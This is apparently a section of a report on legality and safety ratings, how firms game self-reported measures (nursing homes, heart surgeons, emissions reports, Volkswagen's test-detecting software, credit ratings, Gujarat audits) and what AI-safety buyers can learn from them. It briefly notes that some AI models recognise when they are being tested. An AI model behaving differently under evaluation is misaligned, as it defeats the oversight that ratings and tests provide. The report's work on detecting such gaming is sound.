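Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has issued a "legality rating" since 2013. Parliament created it to help fight corruption and organised crime, so it covers much more than competition law. A company can apply if it is based in Italy, has been on the companies register for at least two years and had revenue of at least €2 million in the previous year. The rating is free and lasts two years.

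To get one star, a company and its directors and managers must have no relevant criminal convictions or tax offences. The company must also have obeyed the rules on safety at work, and in the past two years it must not have committed a serious competition offence or received certain sanctions from the anti-corruption authority. Each additional safeguard earns a plus, and three pluses make another star, up to three stars, which gives seven levels. The safeguards include joining an official list of suppliers without mafia ties, using traceable payments even for small sums, setting up an organisation to prevent corruption, and signing a trade association's code of ethics. Acconcia, Alfano and colleagues (2021), in *Public Certification to Fight against Illegality*, point out that the basic conditions are objective, while some of the extra ones rest on "soft rules".

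*Firms' Legality and Efficiency* (Iossa and Latour, 2025) describes how the AGCM checks an applicant's claim to a clean record. The authority looks up criminal convictions in court records, asks the police and prosecutors about pending charges, and compares the application with the national anti-mafia and anti-corruption databases. After the award, Italy's finance police inspect about 10% of the rated companies. Cancellations resulting from the checks amount to less than 1% of all decisions to award or renew a rating, but if most of them come from the inspections, they could amount to nearly a tenth of the companies inspected. The AGCM revoked 72 ratings in 2020, according to *Essays on Private Firms' Information Environment* (Pizzo, 2025).

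The AGCM refuses only about 2% of applications a year. Companies that would fail rarely apply, because they know the conditions in advance. The 98% pass rate is therefore as poor a guide to Italian business as Korea's 91% was to Korean business. The authority also keeps refusals confidential, so a customer who cannot find a company on the public list cannot tell whether it was refused, is too small or new to qualify, or never applied.

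The number of rated companies grew from 90 in 2013 to 9,027 at the end of 2021. The growth is partly self-reinforcing, since Pizzo and Kalash Jain found that companies were more likely to get the rating after competing for a public contract against a rated rival. The share with high ratings also rose, from 17.8% in 2016 to 26.4% in 2021. Companies may have strengthened their controls, or they may have learned which pluses are easiest to earn. A company earns the same plus for signing a code of ethics as for staffing and running an anti-corruption organisation.

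### Whether a higher rating goes with better work

Iossa and Latour compared the rating with how well companies carried out public works in Italy, such as road repairs. They used more than 80,000 contracts from 2013 to 2021 for which public buyers had recorded the completion date or the final price. The average contract was worth about €250,000 and should have taken about 140 days. It finished 63 days late and cost €46,000 more than agreed. Rated companies won about 6% of the contracts.

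They converted the seven levels into a score from 1 to 7 and estimated how delays and costs changed with each point, controlling for the region, the year, the type of work, and the size and planned length of the contract. Each extra point was associated with at least 1.2% less delay and, in their summary, 0.7% less cost overrun. The 0.7% figure seems slightly too high, because their smallest estimate for overruns works out at 0.5% to 0.6%.

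These are percentages of the average delay and the average overrun, so the effects per contract are small. On a 140-day contract worth €250,000, one more point corresponds to finishing about one day earlier and costing about €300 less. A company at the top of the scale would finish about six days earlier than one at the bottom and cost about €1,900 less. These estimates give unrated companies a score of zero, although many would qualify for a star if they applied. When Iossa and Latour looked only at rated companies, one point corresponded to about two and a half days and €2,000, so the rating distinguishes better among those companies.

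Pizzo, whose doctoral thesis uses much of the same contract data, compared 3,772 pairs of companies, one rated and one never rated, matched by industry, size, profitability, number of employees and number of public contracts won. He then split the results by number of stars. The table shows how much less often rated companies' contracts went wrong, in percentage points.

| Problem | How often it occurred overall | One star | Two stars | Three stars |
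|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | 53% | No clear difference | 5.8 less | 13.3 less |
| Contract modified | 23% | No clear difference | 3.7 less | 5.1 less |
| Delay | 58% | 3.5 less | No clear difference | 4.7 less |

Three-star companies did much better than their unrated counterparts, at least on cost. One-star companies did better only on delays. Pizzo suggests that they may hurry to avoid penalties for lateness and recover the money by renegotiating the price. He estimates that the AGCM's scheme cost €15.65 million over the period he studied, and that buyers saved €201 million by giving contracts to three-star companies instead of one-star companies.

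#### Why the first star tells public buyers so little

For public works, the first star is the least informative part of the rating, even though it depends on the evidence that the AGCM can check most thoroughly. This is probably because companies must already meet nearly the same conditions to bid for public contracts. The star may save buyers some work, since Pizzo counts about ten sources that they would otherwise have to consult, but it does not help them choose between bidders.

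The extra stars separate companies that have all passed this test. Some of the safeguards behind them are hard to fake, such as a place on the official list of mafia-free suppliers, while others require only a signature. The stars probably work because a company that bothers to collect six safeguards tends to be well organised in other ways. The result suggests that verification alone does not make a rating useful, because a verified fact that is true of every candidate does not distinguish between them.

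Private customers may learn more from the first star, because they don't run the same checks on their suppliers. Neither study covers them.

#### Correlation and cause

Neither study shows that the rating, or the conduct behind it, causes better work. Iossa and Latour say so plainly. Strong internal controls may help a company to finish on time. Efficient companies may also avoid breaking the law because they have more to lose from a scandal. Or something else may produce both, such as good management, or local courts that punish offences and enforce contracts. Larger and more experienced companies tend to have higher ratings, and although Iossa and Latour allowed for turnover and years in business, they could not measure the quality of management. (Iossa also works at the AGCM, which runs the rating, although the paper gives the authors' own views.)

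If three-star companies overrun less often, the rating helps buyers predict overruns, whether or not earning stars makes companies work better. The cause matters to governments deciding whether to push companies to raise their scores. Iossa and Latour calculate that raising every company to the average score would save €99 million and 316,399 days of delay, but this would only happen if a higher score improved companies' work. If well-managed companies are just the ones that choose to collect stars, pushing badly managed companies to collect them too would save nothing. It would also make the rating less informative, because three stars would no longer distinguish the well-managed companies.

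The outcomes in both studies, such as cost overruns, also differ from the legality that the rating describes. Evidence about legality itself is thinner. Iossa and Latour cite research by Ginesti and colleagues that associates higher legality ratings with less tax avoidance. Pizzo checked the companies rated between 2013 and 2020 against a list of companies that the state had confiscated because of mafia connections. By 2023 the state had confiscated none of them after they were rated. Eight had obtained their rating after confiscation, under court-appointed administrators, which the rules allow. This is a good result, but confiscations are rare, and Pizzo warns that the companies with the strongest mafia ties may be the best at escaping detection. The AGCM's records also contain only offences that somebody has discovered.

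### Whether buyers and banks reward the rating

Public buyers seem to respond to the rating. Pizzo found that companies won about 4% more contracts after getting it, worth about 21% more in total. Three-star companies gained most, with 16% more contracts worth 64% more, and one-star companies gained almost nothing. The 41 companies he traced whose applications the AGCM had rejected in 2021 won no more contracts than before. This suggests that the gain comes from the rating and not merely from the ambition to get one, although the sample is small and the companies may have been rejected for reasons that also put buyers off.

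*SMEs Performance in Public Procurement and The Italian Legality Rating* (Fazio, Florio and Piga, 2025) uses the rating's revenue requirement to compare companies just above and below the line. A company with revenue of €2.1 million can apply and one with €1.9 million cannot, though the two are probably much alike otherwise. This makes for a fairer test than comparing all rated and unrated companies. The paper reports no sign that companies had adjusted their revenue to qualify.

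Small companies with the rating were 1.4 percentage points more likely to win a tender. The average small company near the cutoff won 1.9% of the time, so this is a large increase, though closer to three quarters than the doubling Fazio and colleagues describe. For companies of all sizes, the gain was 0.8 points on an average of about 2.5%.

Fazio and colleagues estimate an equation that compares companies that have the rating with companies that do not, and those above the line still had to decide to apply. A stricter design would compare all companies just above the line with all companies just below it. A small company that fills in the forms for a legality rating may also write better bids. The study offers some evidence that the rating helps small companies win, but it does not fully rule out self-selection.

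The result shows that buyers favour rated companies, but not whether those companies deserve it. Buyers had an official reason to favour them, because the 2016 procurement code allowed extra points for rated bidders and reduced the financial guarantee they had to provide by 30%. Rules like these would help certificate holders win more contracts even if the certificate were worthless. Only the results on delays and overruns are evidence of whether the buyers chose well.

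Pizzo found that the share of contracts that rated companies won without an open competition, or as the only bidder, rose by almost two percentage points. The more likely explanation is that officials with more freedom to choose used the stars as a guide, rather than as cover for helping friends. Favouritism should have made rated companies' contracts go worse than others, but those of two- and three-star companies went better.

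It is also hard to tell whether banks find the rating informative. Acconcia and colleagues found that companies increased their investment in buildings and equipment after getting the rating, by 0.3 to 0.6% of their total assets. The effect was stronger in provinces where banks find it harder to identify reliable borrowers, as one would expect if the rating gives banks information they lack. *Ethical Behaviour and Corporate Financing. The Case of 'Legality Rating'* (Doni, Masserini and colleagues, 2026) matched rated and unrated companies in a sample of 3,905 and found that the rated ones paid less for their debt. However, the government encourages banks to lend to rated companies on better terms, and banks must report to the central bank the cases in which the rating made no difference. Cheaper loans may therefore reflect this pressure as much as the banks' own judgment. Stronger evidence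 would be that rated companies default less often than similar borrowers who pay the same interest.

### What each authority can check without the company's help

| | Korea | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority grades | The company's programme for preventing violations | The legal record of the company and its managers, then extra safeguards |
| What the company supplies | A report on its own programme, interviews and access for a visit | An online application, with evidence of the extra safeguards |
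| What the authority can find elsewhere | Its own fines and referrals to prosecutors | Court records, pending charges, anti-mafia and anti-corruption databases |
| After the award | The company loses five points at its next evaluation if the KFTC has sanctioned it | The AGCM can revoke the rating, and the finance police inspect about 10% of companies |
| Main rewards | Lower fines and fewer investigations | Reputation, extra points in public tenders and easier credit |
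| Companies | 78 assessed in 2025 | 9,027 rated at the end of 2021 |

The Korean evaluators visit the better companies, which the AI Safety Index's reviewers cannot do, and a visit can expose a training course that nobody attended. But the company knows they are coming and has written most of what they read beforehand, so if it leaves out an awkward episode, the evaluators have few other ways to find it. In Italy, the AGCM routinely checks court records, so it can find a conviction that a company has omitted.

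The strength of the Korean approach is that a good programme may indicate how a company will behave in future, especially if it has never had a serious test. A company can have a clean record because it is careful, because it is lucky or because nobody has caught it. Italy combines the two by requiring a clean record for the first star and awarding the others for internal safeguards, and its results suggest that this order works.

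An AI rating could copy this structure, although the first step would be difficult. Some outside records exist, such as the jury finding against Meta on children's safety that the AI Safety Index's reviewers took into account. But there are no records of developers' internal tests and safeguards comparable to the Italian court and police databases. New disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union may create such records over time, through incident reports and fines. For the next few years, almost every developer would pass a test of its legal record, because regulators have hardly begun to enforce the rules. A star for a clean record would therefore be even less useful than it is to Italian public buyers.

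Given the Korean and Italian figures, a hospital that receives a certificate from an AI supplier can ask the issuer how many developers applied, how many got a lower grade or a refusal, and which facts the issuer checked itself. It can also ask the supplier, and competitors without a certificate, whether they have ever applied for one and failed. Italy's authority would not reveal this, but the hospital can require a supplier to answer in the contract, with consequences if the answer is false.

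## Look for signs that firms have managed the numbers

A supplier can answer all of these questions truthfully and still have a better grade than it deserves. Companies study how raters award points, and some find easier ways to earn them than becoming safer. AI safety ratings are too new for anyone to have measured how often this happens. But American nursing homes, heart surgeons, factories and carmakers have had to disclose data for decades, and researchers have compared what they reported with hospital bills, payroll records, air monitor readings and measurements on the road.

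### Why a rating can get worse when more depends on it

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people or firms that differ in two ways. The first is what they would do if nobody were judging them. The second is gaming ability, or how cheaply they can do more than that to impress an audience. A simplified version of the model fits on one line:

score = quality + stakes × gaming ability + noise

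Here quality is how safely a developer behaves, stakes are how much it gains from a good score, and noise is luck, such as drawing a strict reviewer. A developer with a gaming ability of 1 adds one point to its score when the stakes are 1 and two points when they are 2. (In Frankel and Kartik's own model, each firm decides how far to push its score.)

Suppose quality, gaming ability and noise are independent, so a developer's gaming ability gives no clue to its quality. Variance measures how much developers differ. If quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 0.5, the variance of the score is 1 + stakes² + 0.5. Quality's share of that variance is 1 / (1.5 + stakes²).

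| Stakes | Share of score differences due to quality | Due to gaming ability | Due to noise | Best estimate of quality for a developer 1.5 points above the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 1.0 above average |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.6 above average |
| 2 | 18% | 73% | 9% | 0.3 above average |

(The last column assumes that all three follow bell curves.)

A rating can become less informative even if the rater's method stays the same. When nothing depends on the score, developers don't try to raise it, and the differences mostly reflect quality. Once contracts or insurance premiums depend on it, the developers that are best at collecting points move to the top. A good track record while few people used a rating is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform once everyone does. Frankel and Kartik point out that showing the same information to more people can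 make it less useful to those who already had it. For example, a hospital that has relied on a little-known index for years could be worse off once large companies start using it to choose what to buy.

Gaming a rating distorts comparisons between developers when some are better at it than others. If all developers could game the rating equally well, every score would rise by the same amount and a buyer could still compare them. So rising scores across an industry don't show on their own that a rating has stopped working.

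The assumption of independence also matters a lot. *Stakes and Signals* describes a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test, which was used either to assess their schools or to award places at the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students widened when university places were at stake, which fits with richer students preparing harder. Yet the scores also predicted university performance better, possibly because whatever helps students prepare also helps them with their degrees.

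The simple model can produce this result. If the correlation between quality and gaming ability is 0.5, quality accounts for 64% of score differences at stakes of 1, almost as much as at stakes of 0. Above a correlation of about 0.55, the rating improves as the stakes rise from 0 to 1. So it matters whether careful AI developers are also the ones that are good at collecting points. They may be, as answers to the AI Safety Index's survey suggested. But companies can also collect points without being careful, as Korean companies did when they set up token compliance programmes to earn lower fines.

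The model also assumes that quality is fixed, but stakes can make firms improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality* (2012), a blog post on the research, concludes that surgeon report cards affect the quality of care and the choice of patients only when they are made public. A rater who wants the improvement may have to accept some gaming.

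Making a score harder to game can increase gaming. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers show that this can happen when the score sets a price, such as an interest rate, and most of the differences in score come from gaming. Each point becomes more believable and so worth more to the firm. This doesn't happen when the score only decides who gets a fixed number of places. By this argument, if a safety score is made somewhat harder to game, an insurer that uses it to set premiums has more reason to worry about increased gaming than a hospital that uses it to invite the top three developers to bid.

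### Nursing homes that reported on themselves

Since 2008, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars. Brookings (2016) describes the original formula, in which inspectors visited each home and set its starting number of stars. The home reported its own staffing and a set of quality measures. Five stars for either one added a star to the inspectors' rating, and one star took a star away. A home that inspectors gave three stars could therefore reach four because of data it reported itself.

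#### Falls that never reached the rating

One quality measure for nursing homes is the share of residents who have a fall that causes a major injury, such as a broken bone. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked this measure against hospital bills in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025). When a resident goes into hospital, the home must file an assessment that records any such fall. The hospital separately bills Medicare, with codes for the injury and its cause. The investigators took the hospital bills for a year from July 2022, matched each to the home's assessment by patient and date, and looked at whether the home had recorded the fall.

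Nursing homes left 18,369 of 42,236 serious falls, or 43%, out of their reports. One large home in New York had reported three of its 13 falls. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had a five-star rating.

Homes with the lowest published fall rates (up to 2%) had not reported almost two thirds of their falls, and those with the highest (5% or more) had not reported about one third. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because a home that reports fewer falls gets a lower rate, but it makes the published rates much harder to compare. If those shares applied to all falls, a home publishing 2% would really have a rate of about 6%, and a home publishing 5% would have about 7.5%. The second home's published rate is two and a half times the first's, but its true rate would be only a quarter higher. This is a rough illustration, because the inspector general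 saw only falls that led to a hospital stay paid for by Medicare and could not calculate true rates.

The headline figure of 43% probably overstates how much the missing falls distort the star rating. The rating uses the fall rate for long-stay residents, and homes left out 27% of those residents' falls, compared with 54% for short-stay residents.

The inspector general did not investigate why homes left falls out. Profit may be part of the reason, because for-profit homes omitted 45% of falls, nonprofit homes 39% and government-owned homes 33%. But rates varied much more between states, from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. All these homes are in the same rating system, so training and supervision probably explain more of the variation than the temptation to hide falls does, though careless omissions mislead families as much as deliberate ones.

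Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, used the same kind of matching for 2011 to 2017 and found that homes had reported 60% of serious falls among long-stay residents. They then compared the star ratings of homes that reported well with those of homes that reported badly.

| Average stars | Homes that reported fewer than half of their serious falls | Homes that reported 80% or more |
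|---|---|---|
| Quality measures (largely self-reported) | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Staffing | 2.98 | 3.21 |
| Overall | 3.08 | 3.22 |

The homes that did not report most of their falls did better on quality measures and worse on everything else, including inspections. The differences were small, but a buyer can look for the same pattern in any rating that shows its parts separately, and look more closely at a firm that does well only on what it reports about itself.

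In states where nursing homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their pressure ulcers. An AI developer that is frank about one kind of failure may likewise be careless in reporting others.

NIHCM's *New Study Finds Some Nursing Homes Inflate Their Ratings Through Rosy Self-Assessments* (2017) describes a study that found evidence of deliberate inflation at only a small percentage of homes, mainly larger and for-profit ones. This is consistent with the missing falls, because a home can leave out a fall without meaning to raise its rating.

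CMS agreed with the HHS inspector general's recommendations. It is starting to audit a sample of homes' medical records, and it plans to add hospital bills to the falls measure. Medicare payments to the homes are due to reflect the falls measure in future years, and the audits will start with the measures that affect payments. The inspector general's page still lists both recommendations as open, with the next update due in January 2027.

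#### Staff who appeared before the inspectors

Nursing homes used to report their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection. Inspections came every 9 to 15 months, according to *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores*, and some in the industry considered them predictable, so a home could prepare.

In April 2018, CMS switched to daily payroll records, which a 2010 law required homes to submit, to measure nursing home staffing. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* compared staffing figures from the old and new methods for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and average staffing was 12% lower.

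CMS discouraged the comparison because the two methods cover different periods and count hours differently, and an industry representative likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. According to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, payroll records may miss extra hours worked by salaried staff and subtract meal breaks that staff did not take. Differences like these could explain at least some of the 12%.

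Three researchers from Harvard and Vanderbilt found in payroll records that nursing homes' staffing rose around each inspection and returned to normal after the inspectors left, Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports. The way homes count hours can't explain the rise, because every figure comes from the same source. Homes seem to have had extra staff on duty when it mattered for the rating, and their self-reports covered exactly those weeks.

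Most homes' stars changed less than their staffing figures did. CMS gives staffing stars by comparing homes with each other, so many homes kept their stars despite lower staffing figures, as the simple model predicts when everyone has inflated their scores by a similar amount. The switch mattered more for homes that had exaggerated most and for those that had reported accurately. In July 2018, CMS also gave its lowest staffing rating to 1,387 of 15,616 homes, about 9%, because they had too many days without a registered nurse or could not document their staffing, according to a KFF Health News analysis.

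Even with accurate payroll records, a nursing home could keep its star rating while running short of staff at weekends, because CMS calculated the stars from average staffing. KFF Health News found 11% fewer nurses and 8% fewer aides on duty at weekends. HHS OIG found that 7% of homes had staffing below the legal requirements on at least 30 days in 2018, which families could not see from the stars.

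#### The stars still predicted something

Despite these faults, the rating was still informative. People who choose five-star homes may be healthier to begin with, which would make those homes look better than they are. To account for this, Cornell, Grabowski and colleagues (2019), in *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?*, used changes in how far patients lived from homes with a given rating. Patients often go to a nearby home, and these distances change as homes gain and lose stars, for reasons unrelated to any one patient's health. Patients who ended up in higher-rated homes because of such changes were less likely to die or return to hospital.

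Hospital readmission rates differ only modestly between nursing homes with different star ratings. In *Association of Online Consumer Reviews of Skilled Nursing Facilities With Patient Rehospitalization*, 23.4% of patients from one-star homes were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 21.8% from five-star homes. The rate was 22.7% or 22.8% for homes with two, three or four stars. A family could learn something from a one-star or five-star rating, but very little from the ratings in between.

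*Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care* is harsher and calls the five-star system an unreliable measure of performance. But it tested whether the stars distinguish between homes after controlling for the quality measures behind the stars. A family that sees only the stars doesn't have those measures, so the stars could fail this test and still be useful to them.

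### Surgeons who could choose their patients

New York began to publish each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states have also published rates for individual surgeons. They adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that a surgeon who took difficult cases would not automatically look bad.

But a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that the state's database doesn't record. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients who look the same in the data. Eighty are fairly strong, with a 2% risk of dying, and 20 are frail, with a 10% risk. On average, 3.6 die. If the hospital turns away ten of the frail patients, an average of 2.6 of the remaining 90 die, and its death rate falls from 3.6% to 2.9% even though its surgeons are no better.

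Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They compared bypass patients with heart attack patients. Surgeons can often influence who is in the first group by deciding whether to operate, but heart attack patients go to hospital as emergencies. The researchers measured how ill patients had been by what hospitals spent on them in the previous year, and compared the two states with the rest of the country.

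After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were about 4 to 5% healthier than before, relative to other states, but heart attack patients were not. The simplest explanation is that surgeons had become choosier. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

The death rate within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, so a reader of the report cards would have seen an improvement. There was no such fall among heart attack patients, whom the surgeons could not select. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before were about two percentage points more likely to return with heart failure, from a base of 9.4%, and also more likely to have another heart attack. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off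 overall, at least in the short run.

They also found a benefit. More of the seriously ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably treat such cases better. They warn against reading their results too negatively, because they followed the report cards for only a few years and hospitals may need longer to improve. Earlier studies of New York found large gains in the quality of care, but they looked only at patients who had surgery, so they could not detect the selection of patients.

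Later evidence is more favourable to publication. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, report that reviews of the research find a mostly positive effect on patients and possibly fewer deaths, although the studies vary widely. They also accept evidence that doctors avoid risky patients. Both effects can occur in the same hospital. The method that Dranove and colleagues used is a good way to tell which is larger, because it compares outcomes for everyone who needed help, including people the rated firm turned away.

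An AI developer also chooses its cases when it decides which model to test, in which languages and on which benchmarks. The equivalent of the heart attack patients would be all the models it runs, including older versions still in use and those only its own staff can use.

### Factories that estimated their own emissions

American factories must tell the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The factories produce the numbers themselves, so outsiders have looked for ways to test them.

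One test compares reported emissions with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. If factories in an area report much lower emissions of a chemical, its concentration in the local air should fall too. Concentrations did not always fall as much as the reports implied. Traffic, weather and factories that don't have to report also affect the readings, so the comparison can't show which factory got its figures wrong. The test works better for a whole industry than for one firm.

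Another test is to check the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, the probability of a first digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so 1 comes first about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%. This pattern is called Benford's law, and people who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce it. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, departed from the pattern, although the distribution of readings from the EPA's monitors had led researchers to expect it.

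The digit test can't distinguish a rounded guess from a lie, and it misses some lies completely. If every factory reported exactly half its emissions, the digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the figures by the same number leaves the pattern unchanged. The test also needs figures that span a wide range, so it wouldn't work on an AI developer's benchmark results, which all fall between 0% and 100%. For those, a better sign of manipulation would be an unusually large number of results just below the level at which the developer would have to add safeguards.

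Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied digit tests to lead figures over time in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*. They found evidence that the figures had become more accurate, which they call a puzzle. Tests of a wider range of the inventory's data have found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation, though such tests would miss uniform under-reporting.

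Mistakes in self-reports can also make a firm look worse than it is. NACWA, an association of American public wastewater utilities, lists common errors, such as factories that use acid to neutralise their waste water and report the acid as released when the correct figure is zero. ProPublica sent a reporter to Portland to investigate dangerous air pollution shown in the inventory, and it turned out to be a false alarm. A buyer who finds a bad figure in an AI developer's documents should therefore ask about it before rejecting the developer, which may have counted more strictly than its competitors.

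Such checks are rarer than they should be. *Validity and Self-Reported Data* notes that researchers have rarely tried to check the accuracy of the self-reported data they use, which also include counts of prisoners, Covid-19 cases and fish catches.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Carmakers measure fuel use and exhaust fumes in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern makes cars comparable, but it also means engineers know exactly what the car will have to do.

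In a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. Two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory emitted 5 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A BMW on similar roads mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it outside the laboratory.

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that worked out from signals such as the position of the steering wheel whether the car was undergoing a test. The full exhaust controls ran only during tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. (Some AI models can recognise tests as well, without anyone having programmed them to.)

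Volkswagen broke the law, but much of the gap between laboratory and road results came from legal practices. According to European drivers' fuel records, new cars in 2001 used less than 10% more fuel than the official figures. By 2015 the difference was about 40%, so a car with an official figure of 5 litres per 100 km typically used about 7. The old European test gave carmakers a lot of freedom over things such as temperature and how they prepared the car, and they learned to use it. The widening of the gap suggested this, because a test that was merely unrealistic should have produced a roughly constant gap.

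Companies can also be selective about results. In 2012, the EPA found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of about 900,000 cars in the United States. The government alleged, in part, that they had used favourable results from a large number of tests instead of the average. The companies agreed in 2014 to pay a $100 million penalty. An AI developer that runs a safety test ten times and publishes the best result would be doing much the same, and readers could spot this only if the developer stated the number of runs.

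From 2017, the European Union introduced a more demanding laboratory test and a road test with portable instruments. Diesel cars approved under the new rules emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road than earlier ones. New cars also had to start recording their own fuel use. The first results, which the European Commission published in 2024, put the gap for petrol and diesel cars at about 20%, half of what it had been. Plug-in hybrids, however, emitted on average 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, which assumed that drivers would use the battery much more than they do.

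### The traces that gaming leaves

Firms in these industries gamed their ratings in four main ways, and each left a different sign. The table lists each method with the sign a buyer could look for in an AI developer's documents. A sign is a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, which is sometimes innocent.

| Form of gaming | Example | Trace it leaves | Matching trace in an AI developer's disclosures |
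|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Nursing homes left serious falls out of their assessments | An outside record shows more events than the firm reported, or the firm does well only on the parts it reports itself | Few incidents or failed tests in the system card, but more in court filings, customers' complaints or outside testers' own reports |
| Choosing easy cases | Surgeons operated on healthier patients | Results improve for the chosen cases but not for everyone at risk | Different benchmarks with each release, no stated number of runs, and no results for older versions or models used in-house |
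| Neglecting what is unmeasured | Nursing homes ran short of staff at weekends while the rating used averages | The measured item improves while something close to it stays the same or gets worse | Good results on the tests that raters count, but little on matters they can't grade, such as protecting model weights, or weaker safeguards in languages that the tests leave out |
| Performing for the test | Homes brought in staff around inspections, and Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory | Conduct changes when a test is due and returns to normal afterwards | Much better results on published tests than on new ones, or a version for testers with safeguards that customers don't get |

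## Ask who chooses and pays the auditor

A buyer who notices one of these signs usually can't investigate, because the records are inside the company. An outside auditor can, and a supplier may offer an auditor's report as reassurance. But in most industries the company under audit chooses the auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. In every market known to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited party hired its auditor directly.

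A company's freedom to choose its auditor probably does more harm than the fee it pays. Most Korean companies pay to have their compliance programmes evaluated, but only one public agency does the evaluations, so a company that expects a poor grade can't hire a different evaluator.

### Credit ratings

Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, are a well-known example. The company or bank that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate it, and can approach several agencies and use the one that offers the best grade.

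This kind of shopping distorts grades even if every rater is honest. Suppose each rater gives a good grade to 80% of careful AI developers and 20% of careless ones, and that raters make their mistakes independently. If every developer hires three raters and publishes only its best grade, a careful developer has a 99% chance of publishing a good grade, and a careless one has a 49% chance. If half of all developers are careful, a good grade should then raise a hospital's estimate that a developer is careful from 50% to 67%. If each developer had hired only one rater, a good grade would have raised it to 80%.

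Fees can also influence a single agency's judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies on this. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts that banks sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A difference in method alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

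Reputation alone may not keep ratings reliable, though defenders of rating agencies usually argue that it does, since issuers gain nothing from a grade that investors don't believe. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation is a stronger check when a few large firms dominate a market, as in credit ratings, but they conclude from recent American history that even a very concentrated market does not keep reports reliable without a regulator. Reputation also depends on mistakes coming to light. A default can show that a bond's rating was too generous, but a careless AI developer may go years without an incident that reveals a similar mistake in its audit.

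In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to hold back the fee until it sees a grade it likes. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform passed after the crisis, restricted which other services the agencies could sell to the companies they rate. Neither change took the choice of agency away from the issuer. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

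### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested such a reform in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures its pollution and reports to the plant and the state pollution board.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Auditors and plants told the researchers that plants could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. Some auditors probably did not take all the samples.

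The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
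- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. 3ie, which helped to fund the study, says in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the pollution board took part from the start. This mattered because plants had no reason to accept an auditor they hadn't picked unless a regulator told them to.

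#### What the auditors reported

At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. The colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were actually in that range. A reading just under the limit keeps a plant out of trouble and probably attracts less attention than a very low one.

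The table covers all the air and water pollutants, with rounded estimates from the end of the second year.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
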